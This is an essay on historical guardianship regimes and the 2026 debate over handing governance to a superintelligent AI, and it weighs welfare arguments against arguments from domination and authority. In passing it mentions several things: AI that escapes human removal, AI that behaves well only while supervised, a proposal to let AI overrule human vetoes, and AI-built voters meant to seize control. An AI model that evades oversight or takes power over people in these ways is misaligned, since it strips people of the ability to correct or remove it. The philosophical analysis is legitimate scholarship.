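# What historical guardianship and protection regimes reveal about benevolent custodial AI

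## Rule over people for their own good: the idea, the cases and the dispute about AI

Custodial rule is government by someone who decides for others and justifies this power as being for their good. Parents hold it over small children, and courts give it to the guardians of adults who cannot manage their own affairs. States, churches and international bodies have also claimed it over whole peoples, usually arguing that those peoples could not yet look after themselves. In 2026 the idea became part of the public argument about AI, because some people who build AI expect, and some hope, that a machine far more capable than any person will one day direct human affairs. If people lived longer, safer and richer lives under such a machine than they had managed to arrange for themselves, would anything be wrong with letting it govern?

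No AI has yet held that position, but many people have, and their rule produced laws, account books, petitions and death registers. We can use these records to study how governing people for their own good has worked in practice.

### Terms

A *custodian* is a person, institution or machine that holds power over others and makes decisions for them on the grounds that this serves their welfare. For example, if a court finds that a widow with dementia can no longer handle money and puts her nephew in charge of her affairs, he becomes her custodian and may sell her house to pay for her care. The *ward* is the person or people under that power, such as the widow or an entire tribe or island. A *custodial regime* is the set of laws, offices and practices through which a custodian rules, such as a statute on native affairs and the agents who enforce it on each reserve.

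*Self-determination* is the power of a person or people to decide their own affairs, including the power to decide badly. A man who spends his savings on a leaking boat and a country that elects an incompetent leader are both exercising it.

Three further terms describe how a custodian deals with its wards. *Consent* is the agreement of someone who understands a proposal and can refuse it. A patient who agrees to an operation has not consented if she doesn't understand the risks or if the surgeon would operate whatever she answered. *Information* covers what the custodian knows about the ward and what the ward can find out about the custodian. The nephew reads his aunt's bank statements, but she may or may not be allowed to see his accounts. *Exit* is a way for a ward to leave custody, or for a people to end it, without the custodian's permission. The widow has an exit if she can ask an independent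 judge to dismiss her nephew, but not if her release needs his signature.

A *custodial AI* is an AI system that has final authority over people and uses it for their welfare. An AI that advises a minister or lands an aircraft is not custodial as long as people can overrule it and take the work back, because its authority is not final. A *handover* is a deliberate transfer of final authority over human affairs to AI, and its supporters are sometimes called handoverists.

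### The regimes

The table lists the regimes that supply most of the historical evidence. They appear in the order they began, except that court guardianship comes last because its wards are individuals rather than peoples. The last column gives the purpose the custodians professed.

| Regime | Dates | Custodian | Wards | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesuit missions of South America | 1609 to 1767–68 | The Society of Jesus, under the Spanish Crown | Guaraní and other peoples in mission towns | Conversion; protection from slavers and forced labour |
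| Danish rule in Greenland | 1721 to 1979 (a colony until 1953) | The Danish state and its trading monopoly | Greenlanders | Conversion; shelter from outside traders; later, modern living standards |
| United States wardship over Native Americans | 1831 to the 1970s; a federal trust over Indian land continues | The federal government, mainly through the Bureau of Indian Affairs | Tribes and their members | Protection of tribes and their land; "civilisation" |
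| Australian protection boards | 1860 to about 1970 | Colonial, later state, boards and protectors | Aboriginal people | Protection from settlers' abuse; later, absorption into white society |
| Canada's Indian Act | 1876 to the present, with major changes in 1951 and 1985 | The federal government and its Indian agents | First Nations people with legal status under the Act | Protection of reserves; preparation for full citizenship |
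| Brazil's Indian Protection Service | 1910 to 1967 | A federal agency | Indigenous peoples | Protection from violence; gradual entry into national life |
| League of Nations mandates | 1920 to 1946 | Victors of the First World War, under the League's supervision | Peoples of former German colonies and Ottoman lands | Well-being and development until they could stand alone |
| United Nations trusteeships | 1946 to 1994 | Administering states, under the Trusteeship Council | Peoples of eleven territories | Progress towards self-government or independence |
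| Court guardianship of adults | Antiquity to the present | Guardians whom courts appoint | Adults whom a court finds unable to manage their affairs | Protection of person and property |

Most of these custodians also wanted land, labour, trade or converts from their wards. The list is therefore a poor sample of disinterested rule, and anyone who argues from it has to estimate how much of the harm came from greed or contempt and how much from custody itself. Differences between the cases help with that estimate. Court guardianship deals with people whose abilities really have failed. The mandates and trusteeships had an outside supervisor and were, on paper, temporary. The Jesuits opposed the slavers and settlers who wanted their wards' labour.

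### The idea of a handover to AI

By the autumn of 2026, the hopeful version of custodial AI had become a common idea in San Francisco. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described it as a future in which people cede control to a godlike AI and live on in comfort, in a civilisation they no longer steer. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field) existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo distinguished these handoverists, who want humanity to survive, from a smaller group who would welcome AI as humanity's replacement.

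Concrete accounts of how a handover would work are scarce. Teslo quoted one of the more direct statements, from the essayist Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that they judged its aims to be good, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People would have to judge the AI's goodwill before the transfer, because afterwards their judgement would no longer bind it. Teslo doubted that anyone could make that judgement, and asked where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

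Other people in the industry expect the same end without wishing for it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". Ball told a Harvard audience in October that researchers largely agree AI will become better suited than people to run companies and governing bodies, and that they believe this because it seems inevitable, whether or not they think it good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball despises the view and thinks its adherents have misjudged the pace, because had they known five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. Ball also conceded that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many foundations of liberalism might have to be abandoned.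 OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

Predicting that AI will rule differs from arguing that it should be allowed to. If nobody could prevent AI rule, nobody would have to justify choosing it. The moral question applies to a handover in the strict sense, which somebody has to decide on.

### The dispute of November 2026

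On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning after a breakthrough at Anthropic, where an employee had set the company's Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves, and argued that the industry should therefore stop treating that future as inevitable and build technology that gives everyone more agency.

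Three days later, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report about opinion inside Anthropic. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said that a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. Proponents argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. They use the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less, if at all, when the statistics favour the machine. Mills also mentioned an old product slide, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

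The report rests on unnamed sources and gives no count of the employees who think this way. Its other evidence is public and concerns Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei told *The New York Times* that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he foresaw AI systems leading scientific research and giving humans orders. In an essay that year, he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Yet Mills also found Amodei saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. A thorough handoverist would not accept that, because it treats self-determination as valuable apart from its results.

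Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but had a "mixed" view of AI doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. In many such cases, he thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable because it would save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He allowed that some uses might have to slow down or stop while people adjusted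 to lost jobs, and that there might have to be limits on AI building its own successors. He did not say where those limits should lie, and he did not address his earlier remarks, as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attacked the bargain itself earlier in the month. He said that a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if people must lose all control and voice in the future to get it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,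 2026) noted that they left open where the first limit should be and who would check.

So the heads of rival companies, each with a commercial reason to look trustworthy, gave much the same answer about who should govern. Amodei complained that his competitors repeated slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else. The exchange left unsettled where a task ends and government begins. Whether people agreed to an arrangement and can still undo it marks that boundary better than the type of work does. The owner of a self-driving car chose it, can take the wheel back and can sell it. If an AI set the traffic laws and banned human drivers, and nobody could repeal the ban, the driving would be the same but the car's owner would have become a ward. Distributing an economy's resources is also a task, but most people would readily call it government.

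Information also belongs on that list. Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then keep every formal right to overrule their machines but not know when to use it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and no public has voted for it. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the written principles that guide Claude, but the company alone decided what to do with their answers, so Lovely considered the exercise little more than market research. One can object that firms often release risky products without a referendum. Lovely would reply that few companies say their own products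 could cause human extinction. Either way, under the definition above, asking people for suggestions is not asking for their consent, because they have nothing they can refuse.

### What a historical record can test

The reasoning that Mills reported is a version of the *welfare argument*, which holds that custody is acceptable if wards fare better under it than they would ruling themselves. Some philosophers accept that principle, and others hold that no custodian is acceptable, however kind. The argument also depends on three claims about how custody works. The custodian must be able to tell what is good for its wards without needing their agreement (the *knowledge premise*). It must keep seeking their good even though they cannot make it do so (the *goodwill premise*). And someone must find and correct its errors even though the wards can neither refuse nor leave (the *correction premise*).

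History can bear on all three premises. If well-meaning custodians who lived among their wards still misread what those wards needed, the knowledge premise looks weaker. If abuses stopped about as quickly where wards could neither complain nor leave as where they could do either, the correction premise looks stronger. These comparisons are hard to make cleanly, because nobody assigned peoples to custody at random, and custody often arrived along with epidemics and the loss of land. It is also unclear how far the failings of human officials would carry over to a machine. Still, these are factual questions, and evidence can change a reasonable person's view of them.

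The welfare argument also includes the *value premise*, that wards lose far less by not ruling themselves than they gain. Death rates, school results and incomes measure the gain, but no archive has a measure of the loss in the same units. Petitions, lawsuits and escapes give some idea of how much wards minded. However, a handoverist can answer that they minded because their custodians ruled badly, and a critic can hold that contented wards lost just as much as those who resisted.

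## The case that good results are enough

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026, treats the state as a provider of services, many of which machines may come to deliver. On this view, a handover resembles a change of supplier. People want honest courts, safe water and pensions that arrive on time. If a machine supplied all of these more reliably than any ministry, anyone who insisted on human officials would have to explain what the humans added.

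Like Teslo, Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, his term for the wish to see AI replace humanity. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander finds it plausible that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve human interests best.

Handing power to an AI is a matter of degree. An illustration in Parekh's article names five visions whose labels suggest very different amounts of power: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Turkey's Kemalist officers mostly left daily government to politicians, but removed some whom they accused of betraying the principles of the republic's founder, Atatürk. A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. The godlike AI, which Teslo thinks Alexander favours, would have the most power. People would simply prompt it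 to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) quotes this line with "universe" in place of "world".

Teslo estimates that some version of handoverism appeals to 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories and a larger share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is a newcomer's impression from a few weeks of conversations. Williams (2026) says in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that the idea is extremely unpopular among the general public. A handoverist who relies on results alone can treat this unpopularity as a practical obstacle, since on this view a good outcome does not need the public's agreement.

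Part of the case rests on comparing handover with its alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligence. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge with the help of AI monitors. That would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, handover could be the best option left after someone has built superintelligence, but his argument is at least as good a reason not to build it.

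### Handing off to AIs that study morality

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is a much more enthusiastic defence. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under that pen name while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions. He also wants these AIs to think hard about moral questions and change their aims when they find good reasons to, because he fears that machines might otherwise permanently fix this century's moral beliefs in place.

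He expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but developers can build an AI with moral aims in mind, so he sees no comparable limit on how honest or compassionate it could become. He thinks today's models are friendlier and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This is weak evidence, because an adviser gives up nothing by giving kind advice, and such advice shows little about how that adviser would use an army or a treasury.

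Competence matters to him because the decisions ahead are hard. People may have to divide the resources of space without wasting them in a race, and guard against weapons that could let a small group threaten a whole civilisation. Events may also move too fast for any human to decide what to do.

The essay's larger argument is about moral error. Nearly every past society oppressed people on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid going badly wrong. He compares three futures. In an optimal world, AIs have found the right values and act on them. In a compromise world, there are no moral facts to find, and AIs pursue a bargain between the values people would hold after careful reflection. In an unguided world, which he expects if humans keep control, nobody steers towards any particular values. He guesses that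 a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise. If so, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value.

He offers those fractions as guesses, and they depend on contested theories about the value of creating new lives. Totalism counts every additional happy life as a gain, while critical-level theories count a new life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A universe full of barely happy people could therefore be the best possible outcome under totalism and a bad one under a critical-level theory. He infers that people who pick the wrong theory, or never think about the matter, could lose nearly everything.

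Bentham's Bulldog accepts letting humans decide, with AI as their adviser, but only as a temporary stage. He compares a human veto after that stage to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also thinks people would reject the advice they most needed. If a superintelligence told them that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, he expects that most would shrug.

The chess comparison assumes that both parties want the same thing. Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning, so the veto can only do harm. A ward and a custodian may disagree about the aim, and then a veto protects the ward's aim. The wild-animal example shows how far apart the aims could be. Alexander's handoverist puts human interests first, but the AI that Bentham's Bulldog describes would prioritize whatever it found to be right, which might mean giving up some human welfare for other beings.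 It would be a custodian in the strict sense only where what it found to be right also put human interests first.

He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- *Alignment.* People have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming. It might have behaved well on important occasions when it could have misbehaved, or researchers might be able to read its motives from its internal workings.
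- *Philosophical aptitude.* The AI wants to find moral truths and sometimes reaches views that people do not hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether it surpasses the best humans in their field.
- *No lock-in.* It remains willing to revise its values and does not try to make its current ones permanent.
- *Coherence.* Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. He thinks current models fail this condition.
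- *Intelligence.* Its ability matches the decisions it receives, and it gets most of them only once it is immensely superior to people.
- *Testing.* It has done well with smaller stakes, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which people made major decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Commenters on Forethought's website found problems in the list. One asked why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a morality that contradicted them. If it did, people might reasonably call it misaligned, so the first two conditions could conflict. Another posted a critique in which an AI noted that philosophers cannot certify the right answers to questions they have not settled. Testing is also difficult, because an AI that behaves well under supervision may not do so after supervision ends. Bentham's Bulldog replied to one sceptic that people should hand off only if they have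 the guarantees. This defends the principle, but someone would still have to decide when the guarantees were good enough.

He would prefer an early handoff to be reversible, with humans able to take back control through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. If that process worked without the AI's permission, the AI's authority would not be final. The AI-written critique called this safeguard illusory because no legal procedure could compel a far more intelligent system to give up infrastructure it already controlled. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and the host, Fin Moorhouse, also discussed the opposite policy of binding humans so that they could not change their minds later.

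### The reply on disenfranchisement

Handing control to AIs would leave most people with no part in important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if excluding people were a serious wrong, an AI that reasoned better about morality would recognise this and govern accordingly. He adds that humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs directed the rest of the universe.

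He then turns the charge against human rule. He expects digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, to vastly outnumber humans, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of a quadrillion to one, with a warning not to take the figure literally. Humans who kept all political power would therefore be excluding nearly everybody. If digital minds had the vote, they would soon make almost every decision, and power would have passed to them through an extension of rights, which liberals have supported before.

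This answer depends on digital minds being conscious, which nobody has established. It also describes humans as a small minority in a vast electorate rather than as the wards of a wise ruler. One reader of Forethought objected that whoever could copy and rewrite such minds could manufacture voters. Bentham's Bulldog replied that minds controlled by a corporation or a state would not be the virtuous ones he had in mind. The reader answered that the makers could build minds that stayed virtuous until they got the vote, then use their access to those minds to seize control.

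His remaining answer is that, plausibly, what matters about a political system is how good its decisions are, and taking part has value only as a means to good decisions. Citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, and few people object that children cannot vote. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. In any case, he argues, if a handoff would benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a vote, the benefit would outweigh the loss.

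Each comparison Bentham's Bulldog makes leaves out a protection that the people in it normally have. Voters can dismiss their representatives, cancer patients can refuse treatment, and children grow up. Even John Stuart Mill, who defended despotism over peoples he considered unready for freedom, required it to prepare them for self-rule. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that these protections are also only means to good results, and that a sufficiently good ruler would make them unnecessary. The record of past custodians can help show whether rulers do well without them.

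One reader argued that losing political power need not mean losing control of one's own life. The reader noted that most people already have almost no influence over government, and argued that they might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do now. The reader's main objection to handoff was that it would be hard to verify the emperor's benevolence "robustly, forever".

### Authority as a service

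Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has reason to put it down, even if they don't know about the poison. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built on a related thought in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His theory, which he called the *service conception*, is that authority exists to help the people under it act on reasons they already have.

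When two neighbours ask an arbitrator to decide where a fence should stand, the arbitrator should go by reasons that already apply to the neighbours, such as the old deeds and the money each has spent on the land. Raz called this the *dependence thesis*. Once the arbitrator rules, the neighbours should follow the ruling and stop weighing the deeds for themselves, because otherwise they would gain nothing from having an arbitrator. This is the *pre-emption thesis*, according to which an authoritative ruling replaces the reasons behind it instead of being weighed alongside them.

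Under the *normal justification thesis*, one person normally has such authority over another if the second would probably act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the first's directives than by working things out alone. If an engineer knows the load a bridge can bear, a lorry driver will do better to obey the posted limit than to estimate it from the cab.

Raz's test does not require consent. The driver never agreed to the weight limit, but it serves the driver's own reasons for wanting to reach the far bank. A handoverist can argue that an AI that understood medicine, economics and each person's circumstances better than anyone else could pass the same test across a very large part of life.

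Raz's theory also restricts such an AI. Under it, authority varies with the person and the subject, so an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's judgement about drugs but would still have to obey its traffic rules. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that authority extends only to matters in which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would exclude the choice of a spouse, even if a machine could choose better. Raz also thought that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them, which would rule out a custodian whose competence its wards could not judge.

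The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a person does not gain a right to command others just because they would do better by obeying. A woman who would save more for retirement by obeying a financial expert has a good reason to obey, but the expert has no standing to order her to save or to blame her for spending the money on a holiday. A defender of Raz can answer that governments settle matters in which one person's choice affects others, so they need more than an adviser's standing. This answer works better for traffic rules and taxes than for a custodian's orders about how its wards should live.

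### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a custodian with a much narrower task. Their God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It ignores small lies and petty cheating. But if someone forms an intention to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine alters the intention, and to that person it feels like an ordinary change of mind.

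The bioethicist John Harris opposed proposals to improve people's morals by technical means. He argued that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, so people deserve no credit for doing right if they cannot do otherwise. By this argument, nobody would be good any longer under the God Machine, because nobody could be wicked.

Savulescu and Persson reply that a woman who never intends to kill anyone never triggers the machine. She refrains for her own reasons, as she would have if nobody had built it, so her restraint is still free and to her credit. Their reasoning resembles an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man decides on his own to do something that a hidden observer would have made him do if he had hesitated. The man seems responsible for his act even though he could not have done otherwise.

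The second step concerns the person the machine does stop. Savulescu and Persson concede that he loses some freedom, but they argue that his victim's life matters more. Societies already accept this when they allow the police to use force against a murderer.

The comparison with the police is more persuasive about the result than about the method. When an officer seizes a man's arm, the man can still think the officer is wrong and tell a court so. A machine that edits intentions could prevent the crime and also remove his wish to complain. Much also depends on who defines a grave wrong. If the machine classified trying to switch it off as one, nobody could ever try. Critics of domination add that the woman who never encounters the machine is still subject to its power.

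The narrow task has one large advantage for the welfare argument. Almost everyone agrees that murder is bad for the victim, so the machine needs to understand far less about what makes a life go well than an AI that arranges the whole world.

### The argument in four premises

With these supports in place, the four premises of the welfare argument line up as follows. The first three must hold even though the wards can neither refuse nor leave:

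1. *Knowledge.* The custodian knows what is good for its wards.
2. *Goodwill.* It goes on seeking that good.
3. *Correction.* Someone finds its errors and puts them right.
4. *Value.* The wards gain much more than they lose by not ruling themselves.

Conclusion: the wards fare better in custody than they would ruling themselves, and their custody is therefore acceptable.

Evidence can test the argument's premises, but the step from them to the conclusion assumes that faring better is enough, a principle that no historical record can prove or refute.

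A reader of Forethought gave a small example of how knowledge can fail. People keep explaining to this reader why the reader voted for Brexit, and they are always wrong. The reader doubted that even a superintelligence could work out the true reason from the vote. In the historical record, a well-meaning custodian's bad choice counts most heavily against the premise if the wards had already said what would work better. Mistakes that anybody would have made at the time count for much less. For example, a mission doctor who gave a useless medicine to both his wards and his own children lacked medical knowledge, and getting the wards' agreement would not have supplied it.

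The most informative cases about goodwill are regimes that began with an honest purpose and later came to serve the custodian's budget, trade or political friends. A machine would not retire or want a farm for itself, but whoever could alter it might do both, so a change in who controls the machine matters as much as a change in its motives.

The correction premise can be tested by checking how many years passed between the first complaint and the remedy, and who brought the remedy about. It would support the premise if custodians' own inspectors found most abuses and stopped them promptly. The premise would be weaker if wards usually had to wait for a court, an election or a newspaper that the custodian did not control, because a custodial AI with final authority would have nobody above it to force a remedy.

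Evidence on the value premise is harder to interpret. The premise would look weaker if wards who were well fed, safe and well informed about the alternatives still chose to end their custody, particularly if they knew they would be poorer afterwards. It would look stronger if wards with a free choice asked to stay. Self-rule might also affect welfare directly. If people become healthier when they run their own affairs, death registers and hospital records will reflect part of the loss from custody as well as its benefits.

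## The case that no custodian is acceptable, however kind

Some opponents of custody would reject it even if every ward lived longer and more comfortably because of it. They think it is wrong for one party to decide for another who has no power to refuse. Suppose a husband controls all his wife's money and spends it wisely on her, and the law gives her no way to get it back. She may be richer than she would be alone, but these critics would say he wrongs her for as long as the arrangement lasts.

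People who hold that no custodian is acceptable can grant all four premises of the welfare argument and still deny that faring better under custody makes it acceptable. Many also dispute the value premise.

### Kant on paternal government

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant argued that the worst conceivable despotism was a paternal government, in which the ruler treats his subjects as a loving father treats his children. He objected that the subjects, like children who cannot tell what is good for them, must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and that only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. They have no rights, only the hope of favours, because a right is something a person can demand even from a ruler who would rather refuse.

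Kant thought happiness was a poor basis for law. People disagree about what makes them happy and change their minds, so no ruler can derive a universally binding rule from it. The state should instead secure for each person as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. It may stop a farmer from burning down his neighbour's barn, but not make him change his religion or diet for his own good.

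This still leaves some room for rule by an AI. For Kant, a law is just if a whole people could have agreed to it, even if nobody asked them, and an AI might apply that test at least as well as a parliament. Kant also denied that subjects may rebel, even against a tyrant, and he would have given the vote only to men who did not work in another's service. His objection is therefore strongest against an AI that arranges the world to make people happy, and much weaker against a night-watchman AI that only protects everyone's equal rights.

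### Pettit and the kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to a master's power however the master intends to use it. His book *Republicanism* (1997) revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom, and its central example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats the slave and lets him work, travel and marry as he likes. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, which Isaiah Berlin called *negative liberty*, this slave is free as long as the master leaves him alone. Pettit thinks that cannot be right, because the slave can do as he likes only with the master's permission.

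On Pettit's account, people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. An act is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects, so it need not be cruel or random. A tax can be non-arbitrary if citizens can challenge it in public and in court, and can vote out the government that imposed it.

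Pettit builds a further argument on Berlin's point that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. If he did, people could liberate themselves just by adjusting their desires. Pettit adds that the prisoner does not become free by charming the jailer into leaving the door unlocked either, since the jailer can lock it again.

By Pettit's definition a custodial AI dominates its wards, and improving its character could not change that. The philosopher Thomas Simpson challenged the idea that a mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), he argued that enough of a person's neighbours could always join forces and overpower both that person and the law, so if capacity is the test, everybody is dominated all the time. Pettit can answer that neighbours who have not organised themselves cannot yet act together, so none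 of them holds this power. That answer would not exempt a custodial AI, which would already be organised and in charge.

### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's account to explain what would be wrong with being so lucky. His argument runs as follows:

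1. People should want to be free.
2. They are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. Power over people dominates them unless they can contest its use and, in the last resort, remove whoever holds it.
4. People could not restrain or remove a superintelligent AI, because it could outwit any attempt.
5. Such an AI would therefore dominate people, even if it were friendly.
6. So people should not want to create one.

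One reply is that a friendly AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, much as civil servants carry out a legislature's decisions. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but he thinks a government has to do more than listen to its citizens. If it fails to convince them, they need some means of stopping it, and step 4 rules that out.

Sparrow argues that people would still depend on what an AI wanted, even if it were built never to want to harm anyone. He allows that their freedom might survive if its design made it incapable of acting against their interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its aims permanent would also preserve any mistakes its makers had made about what people's interests are.

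He also expects the relation to change how people behave. Dogs and cats work to please the owners who feed them, and people might pander to an AI to make it less likely to turn against them. Even people who were not afraid would find it harder to plan while wondering how their superior would react. He compares this to the position of many women and employees, who learn to anticipate what a powerful person wants.

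Sparrow takes step 4 from other writers on superintelligence and says he cannot judge how likely such a machine is. For a custodial AI, the step is true by definition. The move to step 6 is weaker, because it works only if freedom matters more than whatever the AI would provide. He says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed", so he does not treat freedom as absolute.

### Luck's comparison with God

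Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time. Luck does not go that far, but suspects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. If God replaces the friendly AI, the same steps imply that people should not want God to exist. A perfectly good God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not overthrow God if they disliked the decision. Anyone who would be glad if a good God existed must therefore reject one of the steps.

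Luck rejects the first, that people should want to be free, using two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows decadent and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one, an AI that cannot act against human interests fails to prevent the attack. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when it has good reason to, and it stops the attack. Luck finds the second future better even though its AI dominates people, and concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, the most they can have while still leaving a good enough ruler able to step in when that is right.

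The story of the aliens does show that freedom from domination cannot outweigh everything. But its AI protects the aliens from humans, whereas a custodian interferes for the ward's own good. Someone could welcome the rescue and still deny the AI any right to decide what people eat. Kant, too, let the state restrain people who were about to violate the freedom of others. Luck comes closer to custody when citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents should keep some power to dominate their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. However, Luck explicitly declines to argue that adults are like children.

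The comparison with God is also less of a problem for Sparrow than it seems. Some philosophers accept the conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. The God in Luck's argument is good by definition, while people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour or its internal workings.

Luck's remark about a distant civilisation causes more trouble for Pettit. Suppose kind and wise aliens could interfere in human affairs but would do so only when it was right. By Pettit's test, they might dominate humanity merely by existing, and it seems odd to wish they didn't exist for that reason. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so he could call this a slight case. An AI that ran the courts and hospitals would be a far more serious case.

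So Luck refutes the claim that people should want to be free whatever they must give up for it. But a weaker first step, that they should want to be free unless something more important is at stake, is still plausible and counts heavily against custody. Luck also doubts that a friendly AI would be the kind of agent that can dominate people, so the defence still depends on the goodwill premise.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

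Raz's service conception gives authority to whoever helps people act on the reasons they already have. David Estlund denies that this is enough. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. He is willing to accept the first two but rejects the third. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Darwall similarly argued against Raz that a financial expert may advise a saver but not command her.

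Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, so nobody's wisdom can justify their power. Someone who favors handing power to an AI might answer that its superiority could become too plain for any reasonable person to deny. This may happen in forecasting floods or designing vaccines, where people can later see who was right. It is less likely when deciding how much risk a society should run to get richer, because people who agree on all the forecasts can still want different things.

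Estlund only partly agrees with those who think results do not matter. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. He requires a ruler to be good enough by standards everyone can accept, and he does not think that being the best available ruler gives someone a right to rule.

### Peoples who govern badly

Opponents of empire made a similar argument about whole peoples. The Philippine leader Manuel Quezon said he would take a government run like hell by Filipinos over one run like heaven by Americans. On this view, a colony did not have to show that it could govern itself well before it could claim independence. In 1960 the United Nations declared that inadequate preparation should not be used as a pretext for delaying independence.

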